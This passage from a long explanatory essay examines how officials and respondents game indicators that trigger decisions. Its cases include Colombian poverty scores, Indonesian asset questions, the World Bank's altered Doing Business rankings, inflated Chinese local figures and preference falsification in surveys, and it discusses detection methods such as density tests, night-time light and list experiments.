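Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's next candidate or run for another post later. If they were lowering scores to win votes, they should have done it more when the race was close. Camacho and Conover compared the size of the jump in the six months before each election with the winner's margin in the previous election. A margin 18 percentage points smaller was associated with a jump about 0.18 of a standard deviation larger.

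The effect is modest and based on 132 observations. It is more convincing because the comparison is within municipalities, so it does not simply reflect some towns being more corrupt than others, and because the link disappeared when Camacho and Conover measured the jump in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. They accept that culture affects corruption but argue that information and incentives also matter.

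The evidence on local monitoring is weaker. In the appendix to the published article, Camacho and Conover report smaller jumps in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers. But municipalities one standard deviation higher on either measure had jumps only 0.03 or 0.04 of a standard deviation smaller. The newspaper figures also date from 2004, after the scoring had ended. Newspapers may well deter cheating, but these results give little reason to rely on newspapers for that.

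### Testing for a jump

Researchers need a test for a cliff because neighbouring scores never have exactly equal counts. The economist Justin McCrary published the standard one in 2008. It assumes that, if nobody can control scores precisely, the number of families should change smoothly across the line. In this invented town, families qualify at 47 or below, and a score of exactly 47 belongs in the column for 46–47:

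| Score | 43–44 | 44–45 | 45–46 | 46–47 | 47–48 | 48–49 | 49–50 | 50–51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 |

1. Sort the families into narrow bins, as in the table, making sure that no bin straddles the line.
2. Fit a separate straight line to the counts on each side, giving more weight to bins near 47, and extend both lines to 47. The counts rise by 10 a bin on each side, so the left-hand line reaches 145 families per point at 47 and the right-hand line reaches 50.
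3. Take the logarithm of the ratio, ln(50/145) = −1.06. If there were no jump, this would be about zero.
4. Divide by the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance. McCrary's approximation is √[(24/5) × (1/50 + 1/145) / *h*], where *h* is the number of points used on each side. Here *h* is 4 and the standard error is 0.18.

The result is −5.9. Chance alone would produce a value beyond ±1.96 only about one time in 20, and one this large almost never. Camacho and Conover use a similar method for their yearly estimates, with regressions on each side of 47.

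The test needs many cases. In a town with a tenth as many families and the same pattern, the result would be −1.9, just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. A central government that scores 20 regions cannot use the test, and neither can a company that checks one AI model against one threshold.

It also checks only for a jump at the threshold. The 45,000 people who scored 31 would have made a spike at 31 but no jump at 47, and the interviews held before elections would not show up either. If an official lowered some scores to reward supporters and raised as many others to punish opponents, the changes could cancel out and leave the distribution smooth.

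When the test finds a jump, it does not show the cause. A mayor may have edited records, or families may have hidden their belongings or really sold a washing machine to qualify. Rounding can also produce a jump if interviewers tend to record 47.4 as 47. Nor does the test show which of the 140 families in the last eligible bin belong there.

A jump also makes it harder to tell whether the aid works. Researchers often judge a programme by comparing people just on either side of its threshold, because a family at 47 should be much like a family at 48 apart from the aid. If mayors have moved their supporters to 47, the comparison is partly between supporters and everyone else. Camacho and Conover warn that such manipulation makes the method invalid for the Colombian index unless researchers account for it.

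### The cost and the redesigns

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of roughly 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the survey data. In what they call a "back of the envelope" calculation, they put the cost at around 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost of the kind of manipulation they studied in the country of Georgia proportionally higher, at 25 per cent of initial spending on the households concerned.

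Camacho and Conover raise the possibility that some of the three million were poor people whom the formula had missed. If many were, the manipulation would have done some good, but it was probably wasteful if political connections rather than need decided who benefited. They leave open which was the case. The electoral pattern suggests that politics played a part, but it does not show how poor the extra beneficiaries were.

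Colombia has redesigned the index three times since. The second version, introduced from 2003, had new questions and a secret formula, and the government restricted interviews during election campaigns. According to an April 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes, this version dropped the question on income, which was easy to manipulate, and relied mainly on the official grade of the family's neighbourhood. The note described it as more robust. But people soon asked for lower neighbourhood grades in their records, and no controls stopped them, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), from Colombia's council for economic and social policy (CONPES).

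The third version, in use from 2011, dropped the neighbourhood grade and let each programme choose its own cut-off. CONPES again found signs of manipulation. The number of people with scores below 30, low enough to qualify for almost every national programme, grew by 13 per cent a year, while the number with scores between 30 and 50 fell. One type of dwelling made up no more than 7 per cent of homes in a national survey but 43 per cent of rural homes in the index's records. One family's score fell from 12 to 5.1 after it reported moving from a house to a single room and no other changes.

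Keeping the formula secret had not been enough, because municipalities could calculate a preliminary score before the official one came out. Their staff and residents could therefore find out which changes lowered it. Anyone who can try different answers and see the resulting scores can work out much of a formula without reading it. The invented region's formula would be even easier to work out if the central government published every region's three components and overall score, because the figures for three regions would normally be enough to solve for the three weights.

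Manipulation caused only part of the drift towards low scores. CONPES also blames the weights, which were based on the 2005 census and had gone out of date as the country got richer. Information on 74 per cent of the people in the database still dated from 2009 to 2011, partly because they feared losing aid if they reported that their lives had improved.

The fourth version is meant to stop people experimenting with the formula. CONPES planned checks against other official records, penalties for false information, and a single national database so that municipalities could no longer edit records and calculate scores themselves. Slides from the planning department (DNP, 2020) describe interviews on mobile devices instead of paper. Groups have replaced the score, and Alcaldía de Cúcuta's *Sisben Abece* (2025), a municipal guide, lists 51 subgroups, from A1 for the poorest to D21. According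 to Pabon's comparison of the four versions, each programme still sets its own cut-off, so a family can still narrowly miss one.

This version's formula was also secret, at least at first. In *Experimenting with poverty*, a report for the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, Lopez (2020) describes asking the planning department in 2019 how it predicted people's incomes. The department refused to say, arguing that people could use the information to commit fraud and that disclosure might threaten the country's "macroeconomic and financial" stability. Lopez objects that the state is making poor people's lives more transparent while they cannot see how it scores them. An error in their data can have serious consequences, and people cannot easily contest a score without knowing how the department reached it.

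The Universidad de los Andes note recommends renewing the index often, because politicians, interviewers and beneficiaries eventually learn to game any version. The recommendation is probably right, but renewal is expensive and slow. CONPES budgeted about 133 billion pesos for the fourth version, and the interviews alone were expected to run from 2017 to 2019.

### Televisions in Indonesia

Most governments with an index like Colombia's keep the formula secret, and Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) call Colombia's disclosure unusual in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*. A proxy-means test predicts a household's income from things an interviewer can ask about or see, such as its roof or refrigerator, because most people in poorer countries have no tax records. The test works a little like a tax on whatever the questions cover. If Indonesian households fully understood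 their country's test and responded to it, they would face an implied tax of about 15 per cent on consumption.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether people would respond by buying less or only by reporting less. In 2015 the Indonesian government interviewed 25 million households to decide who could receive aid, and it let the researchers add questions that were randomly assigned by province. Households in about half of the 34 provinces answered a question about flat-screen televisions, and the rest answered one about the number of rooms in their home. A separate draw decided whether they answered a question about active phone SIM cards or about toilets. The government did not use any of these answers to choose beneficiaries, but households could not have known this. They had good reason to expect the same questions in the future, because 26 of the 29 asset questions from the 2011 round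 were asked again in 2015.

About six months after the interviews, in March 2016, the national statistics agency ran its regular household survey, which had nothing to do with aid. Households in the television provinces were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. About 11 per cent of households reported owning one, so this was a fall of about 15 per cent. By March 2017 the difference had shrunk to 0.4 points, which could easily have been chance. The other three questions had no detectable effect in either year.

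Television sales did not fall, according to monthly figures that Banerjee and colleagues obtained from a market research firm covering 85 to 90 per cent of large flat-screen sales. A real fall in ownership would have required sales to drop by 61 per cent in the six months after the interviews, and the researchers could rule out a drop of more than about 4 per cent. At least 96 per cent of the fall must therefore have come from a change in what people reported.

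Households may have singled out televisions because denying that they owned one would have helped them most. When Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the government's formula with the added questions, denying a television raised the chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points for many owners, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet. Banerjee and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, and it does not explain why the effect faded within a year.

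The survey had no stakes, but people gave different answers because other interviewers had asked about televisions months earlier. The same survey supplies Indonesia's poverty rate, so a trigger in one programme can distort figures that the programme never uses. This also complicates Camacho and Conover's use of surveys as an honest benchmark. If Colombians also understated what they owned in the 2003 survey, the survey made the country look poorer than it was, and the gap between the official records and reality was even wider than the comparison showed. Such vague understatement would not have produced a sharp drop at 47 in either source.

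### Mayors and households

We cannot conclude that secrecy explains the difference between the two countries, because they differ in too many other ways. The large-scale changes in Colombia came from people with access to the records, who could alter thousands of families' entries at once and had elections to win. The Indonesian experiment measured what individual households reported, each with only its own aid at stake. Banerjee and colleagues did not look for a jump at the cut-off, so they would not have detected a local official who was editing scores.

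The experiment also cannot show how honestly people answered in the interviews that decided their aid, because those interviews did not ask about televisions in half the provinces, which left no answers to compare. It tested one or two extra questions in a list of 34 housing characteristics and assets, under a formula that was secret everywhere. Banerjee and colleagues expect simple rules to distort behaviour more, and give the example of the charity GiveDirectly, which at first chose families by whether they had a thatched roof.

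The best evidence on secrecy comes from within Colombia, where scores began to bunch just below the threshold of 47 soon after officials learned the formula. This is not a clean test, because over the same period the public was learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, which gave mayors more reason to supply one. Both changes probably contributed, but only knowledge of the formula and the threshold explains why so many scores landed just below 47. Neither study varied secrecy deliberately, though an experiment in Kenya that paid people according to how they used their phones came closer to doing so.

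The invented region's government is more like a Colombian mayor than an Indonesian household. It knows the formula and the threshold, has a lot to lose, and could cross the threshold with six false answers in every hundred. If it also runs the satisfaction survey, it can supply those answers itself.

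## How officials alter the numbers they report

Most of the false poverty scores in Colombia came from people who could type new answers into the records. People who compile an index can make figures up, but they also have subtler options. They can change the method, for example by counting residents who call themselves "fairly satisfied" as satisfied. They can also decide doubtful cases in whichever way helps. For example, if someone fell ill in the invented region but died in a hospital across the border, they can choose whether to count that person in the region's health figures.

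A new method usually applies to every region, so its effects are hard to hide and may help rival regions as much as the intended one. Anyone who compares invented figures with the original records will find that they don't match. A biased decision about a doubtful case is the hardest to prove, because an honest official might have decided the same way. A dishonest official picks the result first and justifies it afterwards, and the evidence of that is usually in emails and conversations, not in the data.

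### China's rank in Doing Business 2018

*Doing Business* was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a firm. *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal World Bank audit, reports that by 2019 the ranking covered 190 countries and used about 490,000 data points a year. These were used to calculate 41 indicators under ten topics, and a country's overall score was the average of its ten topic scores.

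China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. From May 2017, Chinese officials complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank's leaders were then negotiating a capital increase with member governments, including China's. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what followed. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the events from emails, interviews and the building's door records.

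The draft 2018 edition ranked China 85th. The head of the Bank's research department told the president's office that China had "improved in absolute terms" but that countries with similar ranks had improved more. On 16 October 2017 a manager approved the report for printing.

The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team what would happen if it added Hong Kong's data to China's. Hong Kong was ranked separately, in fifth place, and including it would have lifted China to 70th. One aide also asked about adding Macao, but the team had no data for it. On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over and, for political reasons, ruled out using Hong Kong. A manager then suggested scoring China on the better of its two surveyed cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average. But the same rule would have raised the scores of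 competing countries with two surveyed cities. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer wonders whether staff proposed it because they expected it to fail. He had been responsible for the previous edition and had already warned that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

The head of research now advised publishing the real figures with a long explanation. Instead, Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva who had helped to found the report, worked with its managers to find changes they could make to China's data alone. They looked for data points that were open to a "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere. They chose three, which affected the scores for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

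The team raised China's credit score by giving it a higher mark for a law on secured transactions, such as loans backed by collateral, after earlier declining to give it full marks. This item was suitable to change because experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the managers could defend the new mark. The law was also unique to China, so they did not have to re-mark any other country for consistency.

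The three changes raised China's score from 64.5 to 65.3, according to ANI (2020), and its rank from 85 to 78. Djankov replied to the managers by email, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication." The report came out on 31 October.

### Why less than a point was enough

China's 0.8-point gain moved it up seven places because many countries had nearly the same score. The number of places a country gains is roughly the points it gains multiplied by the number of countries per point around its score. There were almost nine countries per point around China's score. If the 190 countries had been spread evenly over a 100-point scale, there would have been fewer than two per point, and the same edit would have moved China up one or two places. Small edits therefore change a country's rank most where scores are crowded, and hardly at all where no other country has a similar score.

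The 490,000 data points average about 2,600 per country, so the managers had to alter only about one in 900 of China's to raise its rank. The seven countries that China overtook each dropped a place, though nobody had altered their data. Even without gaming, one disputed reading of a law could have moved China several places, so the ranks were far more precise than the data justified.

A government can also have reason to complain about its rank when it has done nothing wrong. China's rules had improved by the Bank's own measure, but its rank was about to fall from the previous year's 78th place. That place triggered no formal decision, but returning China to it spared the Bank from announcing a drop, so the managers had a target almost as definite as the invented region's 60.

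### Saudi Arabia and the end of the report

Two years later Djankov was running the research department. The draft of the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. A staff member went to Jordan to check its reforms and found that the data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for the treatment of debts and reduced the estimated time that firms needed to comply with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team had to change its figure too. The change for China had not created this problem because it involved a law that only China had.

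Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the subjects that *Doing Business* scored. Machen and colleagues think the change was probably a reward for the country's importance to the Bank. Djankov also rushed in a new method for scoring the protection of minority investors after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Bank management later called the method technically sound. It may well have been, but an official can still game a score with a sound method by choosing when to introduce it.

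Three layers of World Bank staff were supposed to review each country's data. The Bank's auditors found that staff had not fully completed this review for 37 per cent of the items in the 2018 edition before it circulated within the Bank, but for only 0.05 per cent in the 2020 edition. Still, five of the nine irregularities that staff later reported across the two editions had passed all three layers. The reviewers worked for the managers who wanted the changes, so their approval gave little assurance that the data were accurate. Of 15 team members whom the auditors interviewed, nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it.

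Those eight reported the problem in June 2020, almost three years after the first changes and two months after Djankov had left the Bank. Many staff had feared retaliation, and some on short contracts could have lost their right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. A careful outsider who had only the published tables would have struggled to tell whether the new score for China's law reflected manipulation or an ordinary difference of opinion.

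People still dispute who was responsible. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes Georgieva's statement that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She denied asking Djankov to get involved, and he denied helping to revise the report. Machen and colleagues believed the staff who contradicted them, partly because of strong evidence against Djankov's account: emails and door records showed he was at work in Washington when he said he had mostly been in London. The case that Georgieva wanted the data changed relies more on what others remembered her saying, including thanking the head of research for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly.

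The World Bank corrected the rankings in December 2020. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that, with the corrected data, Saudi Arabia would not have been the top improver and Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten. The law firm's report was dated 15 September 2021, and the Bank discontinued *Doing Business* the next day, as Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report* (2021) records. Georgieva had been head of the International Monetary Fund since October 2019, and its board kept her in the post after reviewing the affair in 2021.

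### False figures from Chinese local governments

Unlike the Bank's staff, who graded other people's governments, Chinese local officials often supply the figures that their own superiors use to grade them. In 2026 the Communist Party publicised several cases in which local officials had falsified these figures.

Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, was named in June for overstating its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million). *Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026) describes the method. The city had previously given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then assigned the plots prices of up to 500 million yuan, collected the money from the companies, counted it as revenue and returned it as compensation for land. It repeated this as many as 18 times for one plot. Someone who checked only the receipts would have found a real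 payment behind each one.

National auditors found that 21 provinces and municipalities had together inflated their revenue by 60 billion yuan in a year with circular payments like Nanning's, according to Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026). Revenue growth and the ratio of debt to revenue both count in local officials' evaluations. Counties and townships often have to reach a revenue target before they receive subsidies and transfers, so the revenue they report can directly trigger a payment. Local governments also borrow off their own books through companies, the most indebted of which must clear their hidden debts by June 2027. The auditors found that 6 per cent of the companies they surveyed had been removed from the list of indebted companies without clearing their debts. Some had borrowed again to repay the old debt, and others had deleted records from the monitoring system.

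Other targets were for investment and trade. According to Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026), a party notice from November, Suning county in Hebei province had to attract projects from outside the province. It asked local firms to take on outside shareholders just before its performance was assessed. One shareholder put in 1,000 yuan (about $150) for a 0.02 per cent stake. The county reported 17 projects of this kind. Nearby Qing county, which had a target for online sales, told firms to overstate theirs and then fabricated bank records to support the claims. Four of the five larger firms that inspectors checked had complied.

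Suning county stretched a definition, since the outside shareholders and their shares were real, whereas in Qing the sales were invented. The same notice describes a less obvious method used by the postal service in Heilongjiang province. Its branches gave customers discounts on international parcels but recorded the full price as revenue. The service's managers had set excessive growth targets and ranked the branches every month, sometimes every day.

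Higher-level officials often had little wish to uncover false figures. Hebei's notice criticizes city departments for assessing counties' figures without verifying them. In July, Xinhua published another notice under the same title, about Zhangzhou and Nanping, two cities in Fujian province. Some of their districts and counties had sent firms sealed envelopes containing the figures to report, or had filled in the firms' returns themselves. The national statistics bureau told the two cities that it had found fraud in three places, but the cities still rated all three "excellent" for 2025. A city's totals are built from its districts' figures, so exposing a district also lowers the city's own results.

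National inspectors and auditors uncovered much of this. The party then published the cases to discourage others. The notices list the places but mostly omit who was punished and how. The cases were picked for a campaign, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice is. The audit is better evidence, though it probably covered only some localities.

Officials and outside analysts disagree about why reported numbers are altered. *人民锐评：严查假数字背后的“假整改”* (张, 2026), a *People's Daily* commentary, mainly blames officials' mistaken belief that numbers make careers, but also badly designed assessments. It mentions a district of Nanjing that bought export data from elsewhere to improve its position. Analysts at Trivium China think the belief is correct, because careers do depend on headline figures, and they expect the same findings next year unless that changes. Their explanation is better,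 since auditors have reported the same practices for years despite repeated corrections.

Henan province changed the incentive after a notice in January exposed inflated figures for outside investment there. It stopped collecting the figure, assessing officials on it and publishing rankings. Discipline inspectors also held officials in the commerce departments accountable, according to 吴 (2026), in *河南：纠治数据虚报问题 树牢求真务实政绩观*. The article comes from the state news agency and quotes grateful business owners, so it is hardly neutral evidence. Still, a county official has no reason to fake a figure that nobody asks for. The drawback is that Henan's government no longer has the figure.

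### Comparing reported growth with light at night

All these cases were discovered because insiders talked or inspectors could see the original records. Neither is likely where a national government controls the statisticians and silences critics. Outsiders then need data that the government does not produce, such as the satellite images of light at night that the economist Luis Martínez used in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022).

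Places generally get brighter as they get richer, because people light more homes, streets and workplaces. Martínez compared changes in light with changes in reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and used ratings from the American organisation Freedom House to measure how authoritarian each country was. His method works even if light is not an accurate measure of output, as long as the relationship between the two is the same, on average, under different kinds of government.

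Suppose that true growth is *β* times the growth in light, and that a government reports its true growth multiplied by (1 + *σA*). Here *A* runs from 0 for the freest countries to 1 for the most authoritarian, and *σ* is the exaggeration at the authoritarian end. Then:

reported growth = *β*(1 + *σA*) × growth in light

In an invented example, a 10 per cent increase in light might accompany a 3 per cent increase in reported GDP in a free country and a 4.05 per cent increase in an authoritarian one. Since 4.05 / 3 = 1.35, *σ* would be 0.35. Martínez compared each country with itself over time, so constant differences in brightness between countries do not affect the result. He also removed changes that affected every country in the same year, such as those caused by the launch of a new satellite.

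He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a country that really grew by 4 per cent would report 5.4 per cent. Compounded over 20 years, that would make its economy look about 30 per cent larger than it was.

Autocracies may really produce more GDP for each extra unit of light, since an economy that grows by pumping oil or building dams may not brighten as much as one that grows by opening shops. Martínez controlled for economic structure, statistical capacity and many other differences, and the gap remained, but no list of controls can include everything. His breakdown of GDP is stronger evidence of exaggeration. The gap was concentrated in investment and government spending, where outsiders have little data for checking official figures, and he did not find it in components such as trade, which other countries also record. It also appeared only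 once countries had become too rich for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Until then, a government that exaggerated its income risked losing the money. Deliberate exaggeration should produce both patterns, but a real difference in how economies use light would not obviously produce either.

The satellite data are another weakness. Sensors of that period could not record light above a fixed maximum, so a city centre that had reached it could keep growing without appearing brighter. If fast-growing autocracies built more in such places, honest growth would look exaggerated. Farming also produces little light, so satellites can miss its growth too. Random mistakes by overstretched statisticians are less of a problem, because they would make the estimate less precise without tending to push it upwards.

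Even if the estimate is right, it is an average over many countries and years. The link between light and output is far too loose to show that one government lied in one year, since a new oilfield, for example, could also explain a discrepancy. The method also compares autocracies with democracies, so it can't detect exaggeration common to both. Nobody was judging governments by their night-time light between 1992 and 2013. If lenders began to, governments could manipulate that measure too, for example by leaving street lamps on.

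In the hypothetical region, satellite measurements of night-time light could provide a rough check on the income component, but not on what residents tell interviewers about their satisfaction.

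## Why people misreport their own welfare and preferences

Only the respondent knows whether she is satisfied with her life, so an auditor has no record to check her answer against. She also loses little by lying. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) points out that people rarely misrepresent their wishes when they shop or invest, because they would end up with things they did not want. A false survey answer has no such consequence. The paper still describes the answers as reliable, and in an ordinary survey they probably are, since people also have little to gain by lying.

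A trigger gives people something to gain by misreporting. In the hypothetical region, 52 of every 100 respondents are dissatisfied, and six of them could keep the government in power by changing their answers. Some might change their answers because they are afraid to complain, and others because they want to stop the takeover.

### Kuran's account of preference falsification

The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987. It means publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one because of perceived social or political pressure. Someone who praises a governor she despises because she feels such pressure is falsifying her preference, whereas keeping quiet about him would only be self-censorship.

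In Kuran's theory, when people state a preference, they weigh the outcome, the value of speaking truthfully, and the rewards or punishments they expect from others. Rasmusen (1998), in a review of Kuran's book, illustrates this with positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A man might want society to choose 30 and feel most himself saying 30, but others might treat him best if he says 80. One voice rarely changes the outcome, so he is usually choosing between honesty and reputation.

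Suppose a dissatisfied teacher in the region values a takeover at 1,000 units. She thinks her answer has one chance in a thousand of deciding the matter, so the chance of bringing about a takeover by answering truthfully is worth 1 unit to her. She also values telling the truth in itself at 5 units. If calling herself satisfied would earn her 8 units of goodwill from the regional government, which employs her, she will lie, because honesty is worth only 6 units in total. A retired neighbour with the same opinions might gain only 2 units of goodwill by lying, and would answer honestly.

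Kuran also assumes that a lie feels worse the further it is from the truth. People who are only mildly dissatisfied are therefore the easiest to sway. The region's index counts the percentage who say they are satisfied, so a mildly dissatisfied person who falsely reports being satisfied raises the score as much as a miserable person who does the same.

In 2006, a national survey in China happened to coincide with a political purge in Shanghai, giving researchers a rare chance to see how answers change as this pressure increases. *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2015) used the survey's questions to build separate measures of expressed and actual support. Expressed support rose dramatically after the purge and diverged from the measure of actual support. The purge is unlikely to have made the authorities so much more popular at once, so fear is the more likely explanation. The result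 depends on whether the less sensitive questions, used to measure actual support, captured what people really thought.

### How a high score can collapse

How much a person risks by being honest depends on what everyone else is saying. A lone critic stands out, but one more complaint is hardly noticeable when half the town is already complaining. In Kuran's model, each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of open criticism at which they will join in.

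In a hypothetical village of ten people, nine are privately dissatisfied. One complains whatever the others do. Two will complain once there are two critics, and the other six will join once there are three, four, five, six, seven and eight critics respectively. With only one critic, nobody else speaks up, and 90 per cent tell a survey that they are satisfied. Then a hospital turns away one of the two people who were waiting for two critics, and he is now angry enough to join a single critic. The other person who was waiting for two then complains, which makes three critics, and so on until all nine are complaining. Reported satisfaction drops from 90 per cent to 10, although only one person's life has become worse.

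If the person who was waiting for three critics had been waiting for four, the complaints would have stopped at three and the score would have stopped falling at 70 per cent. A survey beforehand would have shown 90 per cent in both villages, so a high score is little guide to how close it is to collapse.

Kuran (1989) applied this reasoning to revolutions that surprised almost everyone. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who had organised the opposition from exile. After communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe later in 1989, Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* that people who hid their dislike of these governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

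The theory is easier to fit to a past revolution than to test beforehand, because nobody can observe the thresholds. Later testimony is not much help either, because once a government has fallen, people who were content with it have a reason to say they always opposed it. Kuran accepts that his theory cannot predict when a revolution will come, and says that any theory able to do so would refute his claim that such surprises are inevitable.

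Answers to a confidential survey do not start a cascade by themselves, because neighbours never hear them. People must learn of each other's discontent in another way, such as from a protest or the published results. But the region's satisfaction score could stay above 54 for years while discontent grew, then plunge after a minor scandal, so a trigger based on the score would fire long after the discontent began.

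### Answers meant to change the decision

A resident can also lie on an anonymous form, with no official watching, because she wants to keep the central government out. This is a strategic answer, one that is false and meant to influence the decision that depends on it. Voters do something similar when they abandon a favourite candidate who cannot win to help their second choice. In Kuran's terms, the resident is motivated by the outcome itself, not her reputation. A promise of secrecy may reassure a frightened respondent, but it doesn't change the resident's reasons for lying.

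Economists met this problem when they began asking people how much they valued a clean river or a new park. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, call a question consequential if the respondent thinks the answers might influence a decision and cares how that decision turns out. A respondent to a consequential question will give whichever answer is more likely to bring about the result she wants. If neither condition holds, every answer leaves her equally well off, and economic theory cannot predict what she will say.

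The answer that best serves a respondent can be the honest one. Suppose a town asks residents a single yes-or-no question, whether to build a bridge and tax every household 20 dollars for it. Each yes makes the bridge more likely, so anyone who thinks it is worth 20 dollars should say yes, and everyone else should say no. But if the town asks who would donate 20 dollars, someone who wants the bridge can say yes to get it started and then let others pay.

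Raising the stakes sometimes makes people more honest. *Truth in Consequentiality* describes a field experiment on public goods in which some choices were financially binding and others had no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without binding payments if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This is compatible with Campbell's warning that using a number for decisions corrupts it, because the bridge question asks people about the decision itself, while the region's survey asks about their lives and their answers are then used to decide who governs them.

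Suppose that 100 residents divide as follows:

| | Against a takeover | For a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life | 36 | 12 |
| Not satisfied | 22 | 30 |

If everyone answers honestly, 48 people say they are satisfied. The 36 who are satisfied and oppose a takeover can get their way by telling the truth, as can the 30 who are dissatisfied and want one. The 22 who are dissatisfied but oppose a takeover, perhaps because they blame the central government for their troubles, have a reason to say they are satisfied. The 12 who are satisfied but want a takeover have a reason to say they are not. If all of them act on these reasons, 58 people say they are satisfied and the region's score rises to 61.3. Those 58 are the people who oppose a takeover, so the survey has become a referendum on it. A referendum may be a sensible way to decide who runs the region, but the central government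 would no longer know how many of its citizens are satisfied.

Few real residents would calculate like this. In a survey of 1,000 people, one answer changes the satisfaction score by a tenth of a point and the index by about a thirtieth of a point, so someone with even a slight preference for honesty would probably tell the truth. The risk of misreporting grows when somebody who can reach many respondents explains what effect their answers will have.

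### "Give it a five"

The National Student Survey asks final-year students in Britain to rate their courses, and the results feed into university league tables. *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* (Newman, 2008) reported a recording made in 2008 at Kingston University in London, in which a senior psychology lecturer told students that nobody would want to employ them if Kingston came bottom. If they thought something was a four out of five, she said, they should "give it a five because that's what everybody else is doing".

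The students had a stake in the survey's result, though they had nothing to fear from it. A dissatisfied student about to look for work is better off if employers believe the course was good. Such inflation spreads because, as in the lecturer's second argument, honest students make their own university look worse than it is if students elsewhere round up their ratings. If everyone rounds up equally, no university rises in the rankings, and the ratings distinguish less well between good and bad courses.

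Giving a five instead of a four raises the lecturer's average rating but doesn't change the percentage of students who give at least a four. With an index like the region's, which counts the percentage who are satisfied, the lecturer would gain only by persuading students who would have given less than a four to raise their rating to at least that.

In its *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008), Kingston University called this an isolated incident, regretted the remarks "even if these remarks were not intended to be taken entirely literally", and promised staff an agreed script. There was a similar complaint that year about London Metropolitan University. Attwood's *Probe ordered into 'manipulation'* (2008) reported that business school staff had been asked to repeatedly show students a slide with instructions to "seriously reflect" on their answers because these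 affected the reputation of the university and of their own degree. The funding council told the university to investigate. Wonkhe's *“Pressuring” students on NSS* describes further complaints revealed by freedom of information requests.

These cases show that staff pressured students, but not how many gave in. Several Kingston students complained to the vice-chancellor, which suggests that some were unlikely to follow the advice.

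Respondents who dislike a trigger can also refuse to answer. In 2017 students boycotted the survey in protest at the Teaching Excellence Framework, a government scheme for rating universities' teaching. *In the news* (2017), published by UCU, the lecturers' union that backed the boycott, reported that the response rate fell from 72 to 68 per cent. The national drop was small, but the boycott left 12 institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, with too little data to appear in the results.

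### Counting answers without naming them

Researchers can estimate how many people are hiding a view without identifying them. In a list experiment, an interviewer shows a random half of the respondents three neutral statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and asks how many are true of them, but not which. Suppose the average is 1.8. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, "I support the governor", and their average is 2.3. Because the groups were chosen at random, the extra 0.5 should come from the added statement, which implies that 50 per cent of people support the governor. If 80 per cent say they do when asked directly, about 30 in every 100 people seem to be lying.

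Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) give a well-known American example in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*. Researchers asked white residents of the South how many things on a list would anger them. The average was 1.95 for a short list and 2.37 for a list that also included a black family moving in next door, which implies that this would have angered 42 per cent of them. Political scientists now use the method widely, and Chupilkin (2026) tried it on AI models in *Hidden Topics*.

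The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how they judge the others. But anyone who sees the long list and answers "none" reveals that they do not support the governor, so a frightened person may say "one" instead.

Its estimates are also imprecise, because the neutral statements add variation. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, a survey of 1,600 people has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for a direct question to which 80 per cent of the same people say yes. The 9-point margin is too wide to detect the six points that would save the region's government. Even with about 3,500 respondents, the survey would miss a real gap of that size roughly half the time.

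The list experiment is better at reducing misreporting caused by fear than strategic misreporting. A frightened resident can answer truthfully because she reports only how many items on the list apply, not which ones. But if the trigger used a list experiment, a resident who wanted to prevent a takeover could add one to her count.

### Putin's popularity and Castro's

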